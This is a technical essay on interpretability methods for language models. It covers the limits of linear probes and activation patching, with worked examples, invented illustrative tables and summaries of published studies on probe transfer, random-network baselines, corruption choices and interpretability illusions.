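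A probe can respond to content even if its accuracy after the reversal is near zero. Suppose content moves the probe's output by 1 towards the correct label, and format moves it by 3 towards the label that format had in training. In training, the two effects add up to 4 towards the correct label. After the reversal, the total is 2 towards the wrong label, so every prediction is wrong. Comparing the probe's outputs for "# Mode: test" and "# Mode: list" would reveal the effect of content, because the format is the same in both.

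### When a probe does not transfer

The chain-of-thought study also tested each task's probe on the other 24 tasks. The probes scored above chance in 587 of 600 pairs for both models, but mean AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.663 for LLaMA and from 0.796 to 0.630 for Qwen. Probes trained on labels shuffled within positions scored only 0.518 and 0.507 on other tasks, so a common pattern of positions explains little of the transfer. Probes transferred better between tasks of the same reasoning type (0.71 and 0.67) than between tasks of different types (0.65 and 0.62).

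The reason so much of the score disappears is less clear. The probes may have relied partly on features of their own task, or recovering states may differ from task to task. Any failure to transfer is ambiguous in this way. For example, the Colosseum probe might score 98% on new landmarks but 52% when the prompts say "You are being assessed." and "You are being addressed." The probe may have been detecting the word "test". The model may instead represent being tested under both wordings, but along a different direction after the new one. Or the hidden state may not contain that idea in the new prompts.

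The first possibility to exclude is that a new format has shifted all the scores by a constant, putting every prompt on the same side of the threshold. Accuracy would then drop to 50%, but AUROC would stay high because the test prompts would still score above the others.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets and probed for depth, the number of brackets still open. On ordinary sequences, the correlation between predicted and true depth was 0.67. When the probe was trained on shallow sequences and tested on much deeper ones, the correlation fell to 0.38 and R² fell from 0.44 to −1.00. The probe still ranked the states somewhat correctly, but the negative R² means that its depth estimates were less accurate than always predicting the average.

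If AUROC is low too, the researcher can train a second probe on the new wording. Success would show that something separates the new prompts, but it might be just the word "assessed". Training one probe on many different wordings and testing it on wordings left out of training is more informative. If that works, the wordings share a usable direction. If it fails, the idea may still be present in a different form for each wording, and transfer tests alone cannot determine whether it is.

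### Untrained networks as a baseline

Comparing a probe with random guessing is a very weak test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because they didn't correct for the number of regions tested. The paper proposes a similar test for language models, in which researchers give the network random weights, run the same probe on it and see whether they still get a result.

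Probes often score well on randomly initialized networks because these networks preserve much of their input. Each word has its own random vector, so the average of the vectors in a film review still depends on which words the review contains. A probe can learn to associate the vector for "awful" with bad reviews even though the network has had no training.

To turn this into a significance test, the researchers repeat the analysis on many random networks and compute the p-value as in the permutation test across layers, counting the random networks that score at least as high as the trained one. With 20 networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048, and with 100 it is about 0.01. The paper applies the test with 100 random networks to three earlier kinds of result:

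- Sentiment in film reviews, using the model BERT: every layer did far better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. Later layers showed an upward trend.
- Parts of speech, also in BERT: only the middle layers did better than the random networks.
- The coordinates of places, in the model Pythia-160M: the embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers reduced it to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers improved it slightly.

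A layer can fail this test and still contain the information. According to the paper, part-of-speech information is already available in the token embeddings and survives random layers. The baseline therefore measures what training added, which is closer to the claim that a model has learned to compute something. The place-name result used a stricter baseline, with trained embeddings and random later layers, to separate what those layers add from what the embeddings already contain.

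The Colosseum probe would probably do badly on this test. Even random attention adds some of the vector for "test" or "list" to the vector at the final "of", and it adds nearly the same thing for every landmark. A probe on an untrained network might well reach 98% too. For the trained network to do better, the researcher needs a label that can't be predicted from any single word, with "Life is a test." among the controls and new wordings in the test set.

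Some baselines that suit other methods are useless for probes. The paper also lists random rotations of the hidden states as a baseline, but a linear probe with the usual penalty can rotate its weights to match, so its accuracy will not change unless the researcher also rescales the coordinates.

### Rising accuracy at the last token

Probe accuracy at the last token of a prompt can rise from chance to a high value across layers because information arrives from earlier tokens. The rise therefore doesn't show that the model forms the concept in those layers, though researchers often conclude that it does. In the Colosseum prompts, the last token is "of" at index 16 under both labels, so accuracy at layer 0 is 50% by construction. Any later rise depends on information from earlier tokens, which may have been present from the start at the word "test".

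Abdelwahab and colleagues found that at layer 0 of Llama-3-8B, before any layer had processed the text, probes on the last token scored close to 50% for all four concepts. A probe for ambition that used the average of all tokens was right 87% of the time there. The average also did better than the last token at most later layers, though the gap narrowed with depth. Much of the rise in accuracy at the last token could therefore come from information moving there from earlier tokens.

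To tell arrival from computation, the researcher can plot accuracy at every position as well as for the average. These figures are invented:

| Where the probe reads | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "test" or "list" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Last token | 50% | 60% | 95% |

In this example, the label is readable at the eighth token in every layer, so copying it to the last token is enough to explain why the last-token curve rises. If the label can't be read from any position or average of positions at layer 0, but can be read from some of them at layer 10, the layers in between have done more than copy information. They may have combined several words, or put existing information into a form that a linear probe can use.

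A curve can be flat across layers even when the trained layers contribute to the result. In the place-name example, the trained layers improved only slightly on the embeddings, but random layers made the result worse. Each layer is therefore best compared with the same layer of the random network, rather than with layer 0.

The quantity plotted at each layer matters too. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) plot the average probe score of the positive prompts and call the layer with the steepest rise the "belief point". In Gemma-2-2B, this was layer 22 for toxicity and layer 14 for truthfulness. But their score is the dot product of a direction and the hidden state, so it can rise just because the hidden states get longer. The average for positive prompts also doesn't show whether the scores of negative prompts rose as much. AUROC at each layer would avoid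 both problems.

### Information that can be read but is not used

The bracket sequences let researchers check whether a model uses what a probe finds, because the task's rules are known exactly. Every closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. Sharma and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one attention head on sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The models were right at least 98.2% of the time on pairs of brackets ten or more positions apart.

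Probes on the final layer's states could partly predict depth and the distance between brackets in the nested structure. The researchers then removed the directions that the distance probe had found from 64-dimensional states and measured the change in accuracy on distant pairs. For comparison, they removed the same number of random directions:

| Directions removed | From the distance probe | Random |
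|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | −19.7 points |
| 8 | −1.5 points | −48.5 points |
| 32 | −45.8 points | −75.1 points |

Removing a few of the probe's directions did almost no harm, far less than removing random directions. Removing the depth direction also had little effect. But when the researchers stopped the second layer from attending to the matching open bracket, accuracy fell by 96.7 points in harder versions of the task. Blocking a random token lowered it by 1.4 points.

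The models therefore seem to find the right bracket through attention, and the depth and distance in the final states look like by-products. A similar model that had to match a verb to its subject gave comparable results. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. The fourth run relied partly on the first layer, and blocking attention in both layers had the same effect. These models are tiny and their tasks require finding one particular token, so the size of the gap may not carry over to large models.

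Larger models show a similar separation, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Palit and colleagues traced which internal features of Gemma-2-2B contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which to the next word. Removing the features that contributed only to the probe's score reduced it from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next word. The next word stayed the same partly because they had excluded any feature that contributed to it. Removing features that contributed to both lowered the score by 66.0 and changed the next word in 38% of prompts. Toxicity could also affect words later in the reply, which the test did not measure.

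When the researchers in the bracket study removed 8 to 32 of the probe's directions from the attention queries and keys, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from nearly 1. They did not compare this with removing random directions, and removing up to half of the dimensions might do damage whichever ones they chose. Still, the result suggests that the attention step uses some of the same information. The probes read the state after the last layer, when all attention is finished, so removing a direction there can affect only the final prediction. Researchers who claim that a model does not use some information therefore have to specify where in the computation they removed it.

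## What activation patching can attribute

To find out whether a model uses the information in a hidden state, a researcher has to change the state and measure the effect on the output. Activation patching does this by replacing the state with one that the model produced for another prompt. The meaning of the result depends heavily on how the two prompts differ.

### From two prompts to one number

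In this example, the clean prompt is "Complete the sentence. The Colosseum is in the city of", and the corrupted prompt has "Louvre" in place of "Colosseum". Both prompts have 11 tokens, with the landmark at index 6. The measure is the logit difference, which is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris".

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, saving the hidden states and the logit difference.
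2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace the hidden state at one layer and position with the saved one. The later layers then work from the replacement.
4. Record the new logit difference, and repeat for other layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 for the clean prompt, −2.0 for the corrupted prompt and 1.5 after the patch. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

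normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1.5 + 2.0) / (3.0 + 2.0) = 0.7

The patch restored 70% of the gap, which is 0.7 on a scale where 0 means it changed nothing and 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference.

Activation patching works only when the measured output differs substantially between the two prompts. The model will probably answer "Rome" whether the inserted sentence is "This is a test." or "This is a list." If the logit differences are 3.0 and 2.9, the gap is only 0.1, and a stray change of 0.05 counts as half the effect. Patching cannot explain a difference between hidden states that doesn't affect the measured output, so to study test awareness, the researcher needs a question that the model answers differently when the prompt mentions a test.

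Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference to probability because the parts of a model add their contributions to the logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is even less useful for exploring a model because it changes only when the top answer does. If several parts contribute moderately, accuracy may reflect only the one that changes the top answer.

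The logit difference can also be misleading. A patch that only damages the model may push the two logits together, which moves the difference from −2.0 to 0. The normalised effect is then 0.4, although the model is no better at recalling Rome. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's score separately. If the score for "Paris" fell and the score for "Rome" did not rise, the patch probably just damaged the model.

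### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

The researcher can also patch in the other direction, inserting corrupted states into the clean run to see whether the model stops answering "Rome". If it does, the clean state that was replaced is necessary for the answer, given the rest of the clean run. Patching a clean state into the corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, given the rest of the corrupted run.

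The two tests can disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit, a group of connected parts that produces a behaviour, in which A and B feed into C and only C affects the output. The table lists the single patches that have an effect:

| Circuit | Restoring with clean values | Breaking with corrupted values |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B (AND) | C only | A, B or C |
| C needs either A or B (OR) | A, B or C | C only |

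Restoring A has no effect in the AND circuit while B is still corrupted, and corrupting A has no effect in the OR circuit while B still works. A researcher who patches one part at a time, and only restores parts or only corrupts them, can therefore miss two of the three parts.

Trained models contain something like OR circuits. Some attention heads, called backup heads, do little until another head is disabled, then take over much of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the compensation was about 70%. At that rate, disabling a head that normally adds 1.0 to the logit difference would lower the total by only 0.3. Other heads work against the correct answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can appear to restore more than 100% of the behaviour.

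Patching a part of a model and deleting it (ablation) measure different things. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for a simplified model whose parts each add a contribution to one score. Patching a part changes the score by the difference between its contributions on the two prompts, whereas deleting it changes the score by the size of its contribution on the current prompt.

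For example, suppose two parts each contribute +1.0 on the clean prompt and −0.5 on the corrupted one, and the sign of the total decides the answer. The totals are 2.0 and −1.0. Patching one part's clean value into the corrupted run gives 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5, which changes the answer. Deleting one part from the corrupted run gives −0.5, which does not. Each part therefore looks decisive when patched but dispensable when deleted, even though neither compensates for the other. Khemais tested the theory on small transformers trained on artificial tasks, so the paper does not establish how often this happens in large language models.

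### The edges of a patching map

Researchers usually present the results as a map with one row per layer and one column per position. The map below is an invented example for a 32-layer model. Each cell gives the normalised effect of restoring all the tokens in that column together.

| After layer | Tokens 1 to 5 | Landmark (6) | Tokens 7 to 10 | Final "of" (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
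| 10 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The first and last rows and the first column would look the same whatever mechanism the model used:

- Tokens 1 to 5 come before the first difference, so their states are identical in both runs and patching them changes nothing.
- At layer 0, tokens 7 to 11 are identical too. Replacing the landmark's state turns the corrupted input into the clean one, so the effect is exactly 1.
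- After layer 32, the next-token logits depend only on the final token's state. Patching that state reproduces the clean output, and patching any other does nothing.

A network with random weights would show the same edges, as long as its logit difference differed between the two prompts. A researcher who reports that "early layers process the landmark and late layers process the answer" may be describing only these edges. If the prompts differ in two tokens, patching at layer 0 guarantees an effect of 1 only when both tokens are patched, because patching one creates a third prompt.

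The informative part of the map shows where control passes from the landmark to the final token. In this example, that happens mostly between layers 10 and 20, and tokens 7 to 10 have little effect at the layers shown. In a different model, control might pass earlier, more gradually or through the tokens in between.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) maps the effects of patching by layer and position in models that recover from damaged input. One model was a 10-layer transformer without feed-forward blocks, trained on number sequences. Garg and Beck inserted clean hidden states into runs on sequences with corrupted numbers. In the first layer, patching a corrupted position moved the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as patching an unchanged one. Unchanged positions began to have the larger effect within the first half of the network, and by the late layers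 nearly all of the effect was at the final position.

Garg and Beck describe this as a two-phase process of repair. Some shift was inevitable, because control has to start at the changed tokens and end at the final one. The reversal also remained when they left out the final position, which is more informative because it shows that the other unchanged tokens came to matter more than the changed ones. Pretrained language models showed the same order, but the depth of the reversal varied with the task.

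### When a patch works at layer 20

The 0.70 in the invented map shows that by layer 20 the final token's state contains enough information to close most of the gap. Like a probe result, it does not show that layer 20 computed the information, which might have reached that token in an earlier layer.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in one layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. The circuit needs both the head and the neuron, but restoring only the neuron's output from the clean run brings back "Prize", because that output already reflects what the head did.

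A researcher can attribute the information to a layer by patching only what its attention part or feed-forward part adds to the residual stream. Garg and Beck separated these contributions in their 10-layer model. At corrupted positions in the first layer, most of the effect came through the existing stream and little through the attention output. Accuracy also stayed close to normal on average when they disabled all eight heads of a single layer, so the repair did not seem to depend on any one layer's heads.

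Path patching is even more specific because it lets a change reach only one chosen later part of the model. It can show whether a head affects the output through a second head, or affects it directly while the second head strengthens or weakens its signal. Patching either head in the ordinary way would give the same result in both cases.

### A patch traces only the difference between the prompts

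For "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the correct answer is "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt this sentence, each suited to a different question:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | The recipient's name | Where the model represents that name |
| John and Mary … Mary | The recipient is now John, the first person named | The recipient's identity and position together |
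| Mary and John … Mary | The recipient is now John, still the second person named | The recipient's identity without the position |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | Whether the model registers the repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | Every name, and no name occurs twice | Every part involved in the task |

Suppose a hidden state encodes only that the recipient is the second person named. Restoring it could help in the second row, where the corrupted prompt names the recipient first, but not in the third row, because the state would be the same in both runs. Comparing the two rows therefore shows whether the model relies on position.

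The remaining combination, "Mary and John … John", changes the recipient's position but not her name. The correct answer is therefore "Mary" in both prompts, which leaves patching little or no gap in logit difference to restore. To study position with this pair, the researcher would need another measure, such as a head's attention to Mary.

The same limit applies to the Colosseum example. Changing "Colosseum" to "Louvre" traces the landmark, changing "city" to "country" traces which fact the prompt asks for, and translating the prompt into Italian traces the language. None of these patches would find a part of the model that does the same thing for both prompts. For instance, a part that makes the model answer with a city would show no effect when the researcher swaps one landmark for another, even though the model might be unable to answer without it.

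The method of corruption can also change which layers seem important. In an influential early study, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens instead of writing a second prompt, then tested which clean states restored the model's prediction of the fact. Their results pointed to feed-forward parts in the early and middle layers at the subject's last token.

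Zhang and Nanda repeated the test in GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts, both adding noise and replacing the subject with another of equal length. They restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, which did not stand out under replacement. When they varied the number of layers patched together, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

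Zhang and Nanda do not conclude that the noise results are wrong. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacement gave the sharper peaks. The two methods test different things. Noise can destroy all information about the subject, including that it is a landmark, while replacement changes only which landmark it is. Zhang and Nanda also suspect that noise puts the model off-distribution. They recommend replacement, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that noise has since fallen out of use.

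### Swapping two framings of one question

*StateSwap* studies prompt wording by patching between prompts that ask for the correct option and prompts that ask for the wrong ones. The two framings are matched in length and end in the same added token. Using 50 separate questions, the researchers found that the framings were easiest to distinguish in layers 11 to 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B and layers 21 to 40 of GLM-4-9B. They then replaced the final token's states in those layers with the states from the other framing.

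The table gives accuracy on MMLU and on MedQA-CH, a set of medical questions in Chinese:

| Model and dataset | Find the correct option | After the swap | Find the wrong options | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.5% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| Qwen, MedQA-CH | 77.1% | 80.3% | 74.4% | 77.5% |
| GLM, MMLU | 66.5% | 69.2% | 68.7% | 72.4% |
| GLM, MedQA-CH | 75.9% | 76.8% | 73.5% | 77.9% |

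The swap changes the models' answers, so the patched states affect the output. It is less clear whether they do so by carrying the framing. If each state carried its framing's strengths and weaknesses, a prompt's accuracy should fall when it receives a state from the less accurate framing. But all eight accuracy figures in the table rose. On MedQA-CH, for example, Qwen was more accurate when asked for the correct option, yet giving that prompt the other framing's state raised its accuracy further.

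One possible explanation is that a patched run combines two readings of the same question. For Qwen on MedQA-CH, a simple vote over both framings without patching reached 80.2%, almost the same as the best swap. The scoring could also contribute. The researchers ran two wordings of each framing and counted a tie as wrong, so a question counted as correct only if both wordings gave the right answer. A swap that made the two wordings agree more often would raise measured accuracy even if single runs were no more accurate.

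The controls show that the content of the state matters. On a similarity score with a maximum of 1, the median reply after a swap scored 0.88 against the original reply. Replacing the states with zeros lowered this to 0.66, and random states saved from the same token lowered it to 0.62. But the researchers drew the random states separately for each layer, so neighbouring layers could receive states from different prompts. This could disrupt the model more than a full set of states from one unrelated prompt would.

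None of these controls isolates the effect of the framing. Because each framing had two wordings, the researchers could have swapped states between two prompts that both asked for the correct option. If that swap had changed the answers as much, ordinary variation in wording would have been enough to explain the result.

*StateSwap* also moved the added token to earlier positions in the prompt, and after the swap more than 95% of replies were incoherent or unusable. The researchers infer that the token has to follow the whole question. They would need the failure rate for a misplaced token without a swap to rule out the placement itself as the cause.

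### Patching between instructions and examples

A prompt can convey a task through an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", or through examples, such as "Japan: Tokyo" and "Chile: Santiago". These prompts differ too much in length and format to patch token by token. Two studies instead averaged the outputs of attention heads over many prompts and inserted the averages, which contain little information about any single question.

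In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) averaged each attention head's output at the last token, inserted that average into a prompt that did not reveal the task, and scored the head by how much the correct answer's probability rose. They did this separately for instructions and examples, then compared the 20 highest-scoring heads from each. The two sets shared only 7 heads in the two Llama models with 3 billion parameters, and only 4 in the two with 8 billion. This is still far more than chance, since two random sets of 20 from the larger model's 1,024 heads would share 0.4 heads on average.

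The uninformative prompts differed between the two styles. For prompts with examples, Davidson and colleagues shuffled the answers, which kept the format and vocabulary. For instructions, they substituted a sampled string of tokens, a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for another task, each of similar length and probability to the original. This matching makes it unlikely that a head scored well only because of the prompt's length or improbability. But the test for examples traces how questions pair with answers, while the test for instructions traces everything the instruction conveys. That difference could explain some of the disagreement about heads.

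*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much more overlap because it selected heads differently. It translated each head's output into the nearest words in the vocabulary and looked for heads whose words described the task, such as "cities" for naming capitals. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of these heads across 17 tasks. The criterion was lenient, since a head qualified if one of its top ten words matched the task in at least 10% of prompts.

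Yang and colleagues then patched the heads' average outputs into bare prompts such as "Japan:". Outputs from instructions and from examples had similar effects, recovering between 10% and 90% of performance depending on the task. As a control, they patched the same heads with outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency. This did not have the same effect, so the heads contribute something specific to the task. They multiplied the average outputs to strengthen the effect, so some patched values may be larger than the model normally produces.

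These results are compatible because a head can produce a readable description of the task under both styles without being among the 20 with the largest effect. Two different lists of heads are also weak evidence of two different mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a simple copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data and used an automated patching search to find the circuit for each frequency level.

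The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, but connections found for one frequency level also helped at the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of connections shared by most levels recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search at the same level also gave different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to apply two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the two.

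A researcher comparing prompt styles should therefore test the heads found with one style on the other. Davidson and colleagues did a version of this by selecting heads using one style and pairing them with average outputs from the other. Accuracy mostly fell less when they paired instruction-selected heads with outputs from examples than when they did the reverse. The two sets of heads are therefore not fully interchangeable.

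### Control positions

Replacing a hidden state can disrupt a model at almost any position, so a patch at the position of interest needs comparison patches elsewhere. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, used several comparison patches while studying how Pythia models learn to complete sentences with two names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". For a period early in training, the models prefer "John", the repeated name.

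In layers 3 to 5 of the model with 160 million parameters, Dahiya and Blondin replaced the state at the second "John" with one from a sentence that has "Alice" there. They also tried random vectors of the same length as the original state, both there and at three other positions. The table gives the change in the logit difference, where a positive number favours the correct name:

| Position | Replacement | Early in training | Fully trained |
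|---|---|---|---|
| Second mention of the repeated name | From the matched sentence | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Second mention of the repeated name | Random | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| First mention of the repeated name | Random | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| The other name | Random | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Token after the first mention | Random | −0.815 | −4.450 |

The matched and random replacements have almost the same effect at the second mention, so the new name contributes practically nothing and the change comes from losing the original state. A researcher who ran only the matched replacement might have concluded that the model was using the name "Alice".

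The token after the first mention was a control with no special role in the task. Disrupting it still changed the fully trained model by −4.450, more than disrupting the second mention did. A large effect is therefore not unique to the second mention, but of the positions tested, only the second mention had an effect that changed sign during training. Dahiya and Blondin limit their claim to this reversal. They add that replacing the whole state cannot show whether the repetition, the name or some other feature was responsible.

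To find out whether the name mattered, they selected a set of heads that favoured the repeated name and replaced only the value vectors those heads read at its first mention, using vectors from a prompt with the other name in that position. In all four models tested, the heads' contribution moved towards the substituted name. Random replacement cannot provide this kind of evidence, because a random vector has no content for the output to move towards.

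Patching by index also requires a corruption that leaves the number of tokens unchanged. Garg and Beck corrupted prompts for pretrained models in four ways, but patched only those with replaced or misspelled words, because deleting words or inserting sentences shifts later tokens. Their patching results therefore do not cover recovery from missing text.

In the original Colosseum pair, the test prompt is longer than the plain prompt, so a patch from the test prompt into the plain prompt has to match the final tokens by role. The saved state still carries information about its original index. Also patching from the lunch prompt, which is as long as the test prompt, shows how much of the effect any added sentence would produce.

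Patching effects with opposite signs can also cancel when summed over positions, as they did in the rankings by Haklay and colleagues. Researchers should report the positions separately, or give the sum of the absolute values next to the signed sum. However, the absolute sum grows with noise at every position included.

### Control can come before readability

A hidden state can affect the answer before a given readout can detect the answer in that state. Velmurugan tested this in the study of number tokens and animal names. A system prompt told the model that it loved a certain number, and the model then completed "My favorite animal is the". The test used 18 animals and 128 pairs of numbers. Each number was a single token, so the two prompts in a pair had the same length.

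Velmurugan replaced the final token's state at five depths in one prompt (the recipient) with the state from the other (the donor). A regression then estimated how much each animal's score in the patched run changed with its score in the unpatched donor run, holding its score in the unpatched recipient run constant. A coefficient of 0 means the donor has no control over the patched score, and 1 means the patched score changes one for one with the donor's.

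| Approximate depth of the patch | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 50% | 0.038 | 0.773 |
| 75% | 0.592 | 0.938 |
| 90% | 0.780 | 0.948 |
| 97% | 0.974 | 0.984 |

At half depth, the donor's state already has most of the control in the larger model and almost none in the smaller one. This difference is the main finding, since the values near 1 at the bottom of a patching map are predictable. Averaged over depth, donor control rose from 0.254 in the smaller model to 0.540 in the larger one, with an increase for all 18 animals. The larger model has 80 layers and the smaller one 32, but the difference remained when both had eight layers left to run (0.948 against 0.592).

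For comparison, Velmurugan applied the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the same token's state at each layer to read the animals' scores, and measured how well these scores correlated, across numbers, with the model's actual preferences. Averaged over depth, the correlation was 0.259 in the smaller model and 0.269 in the larger one, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. In the larger model, the readout reached half its final value only at about 74% of the network's depth, whereas the patched state already largely determined the answer by half depth.

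The controls support the causal result. Patching a state into its own run changed nothing, as it should, and shuffling the donors brought the coefficients close to zero. Shuffling had also exposed a mistake in an earlier version of the analysis, which used subtraction and so put the recipient's score into both the donor measure and the outcome. The two could correlate even when the donor had no influence, so Velmurugan replaced the subtraction with the regression before comparing the two models.

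The study shows that a weak reading through the output matrix is poor evidence that a state has no control over the answer. The information may still have been readable, because the output matrix suits the last layers best, and a probe trained at half depth might find the animal there in another form.

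## Checking whether a patch used the model's normal computation

When a patch changes the answer, it shows that the inserted values can control the output, but not that they do so on ordinary prompts. The patch may have created a hidden state unlike those the model normally produces, or combined ordinary states in an unusual way. Later layers still compute an output from the patched states, and that output can happen to be the expected answer.

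### Two directions that work only together

The clearest example comes from patching along a single direction instead of replacing the whole state. If v is a vector of length 1, a patch from prompt A into prompt B gives

patched state = h(B) + [v · h(A) − v · h(B)] v

B's state now has A's reading along v, and everything at right angles to v stays the same. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction the model does not normally use. They add two directions that are at right angles to each other:

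- The disconnected direction differs between the prompts, but later computation ignores it.
- The dormant direction would affect the output if it changed, but it has the same value for both prompts.

Suppose one part of a model holds two numbers, (2, 0) for the Colosseum prompt and (−2, 0) for the Louvre prompt. Later layers ignore the first number and add the second to the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris". Patching from the Colosseum prompt into the Louvre prompt gives:

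| Patch along | Patched values | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (2, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate | (−2, 0) | 0 |
| Both coordinates separately (the whole vector) | (2, 0) | 0 |
| The diagonal, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 2) | +2 |

The two prompts' readings along the diagonal are √2 and −√2, so the patch adds 2√2 times v, which is (2, 2). The second number becomes 2, which neither prompt produces, and the answer moves towards "Rome". On ordinary prompts, this part of the model contributes nothing to the choice between the cities.

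Methods that search for an effective direction can find such combinations. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a chosen answer. In GPT-2 small, they looked for a direction representing which name comes first in sentences like the one about John and Mary. They searched the residual stream and the neurons of the ninth layer's feed-forward part, which earlier research had found to contribute little to this task. That part has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on its output.

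The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the other name. Above 100%, the other name has the higher logit on average, as intended.

| Location | Direction from DAS | Same direction without its ignored part | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the ninth feed-forward part | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after the ninth layer | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

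Each direction in the residual stream affects some later part of the model, so "ignored" in the second row means not used by three attention heads that account for most of the model's performance on this task. In the residual stream, patching along the direction works almost as well without the ignored part. In the feed-forward neurons, removing the ignored part eliminates most of the effect, and patching the whole vector does not help at all.

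Overfitting does not explain the result, because the test sentences used new names and templates. DAS also found a direction with a stronger effect after the researchers replaced the feed-forward weights with random matrices, so the effect does not depend on anything learned in the original weights.

Makelov and colleagues expect the problem wherever one part of the model passes information to another through the residual stream and a feed-forward layer lies between them. They acknowledge that the neurons could instead contain two real signals that cancel. In the small example, these would lie along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). They consider it unlikely that so many layers would contain strong signals that cancel almost exactly.

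The same mechanism may explain why a method for overwriting facts in a model's weights works even in layers that don't seem to store those facts. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where the model stores a fact.

### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this geometry "will be common". They regard it as a fact about how networks represent information, not an illusion.

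Wu and colleagues also argue that the test can reject a good direction. They use a toy network from the original paper, with hidden values (x, 0, x) and an output equal to twice the second value plus the third. The third value carries the input to the output. When they removed the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output, a patch from input 5 into input 1 gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

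The output drops because they did not rescale the remaining part to length 1. With rescaling, which the patching formula requires, the output is 5, but the diagonal through the first two values also passes the test. The network has only one output, so both directions become (0, 2, 1) once the ignored part is removed. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test would distinguish good directions from bad ones in GPT-2, where the feed-forward part has 768 outputs.

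Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The patch in the feed-forward neurons switched the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction, and they treat the lower figure as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage reduction can exaggerate a trivial change, since lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the logit difference. This is less of a concern in GPT-2, where the average logit difference was about 3.5, so a 46.7% reduction lowers the odds for the correct name from about 33:1 to about 6.5:1.

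The original paper also reported the problem for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, but it trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may not work for any other fact. Neither paper measured how many published results depend on a combination of disconnected and dormant directions.

Patching in the residual stream reduces the risk, because everything earlier layers pass on at the patched token position goes through it. Replacing the whole hidden state there rules out this particular construction, because the model itself produced the inserted vector.

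### How interventions leave the ordinary range

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (November 2025), Grant, Han and colleagues examined three kinds of intervention in Llama-based models: adding the average difference between two conditions, using DAS, and replacing states with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few learned directions. All three moved the states further from the natural distribution than natural variation would explain. They tested one published set-up for each method and did not measure whole-state patches, so the study does not establish how common the problem is across the field.

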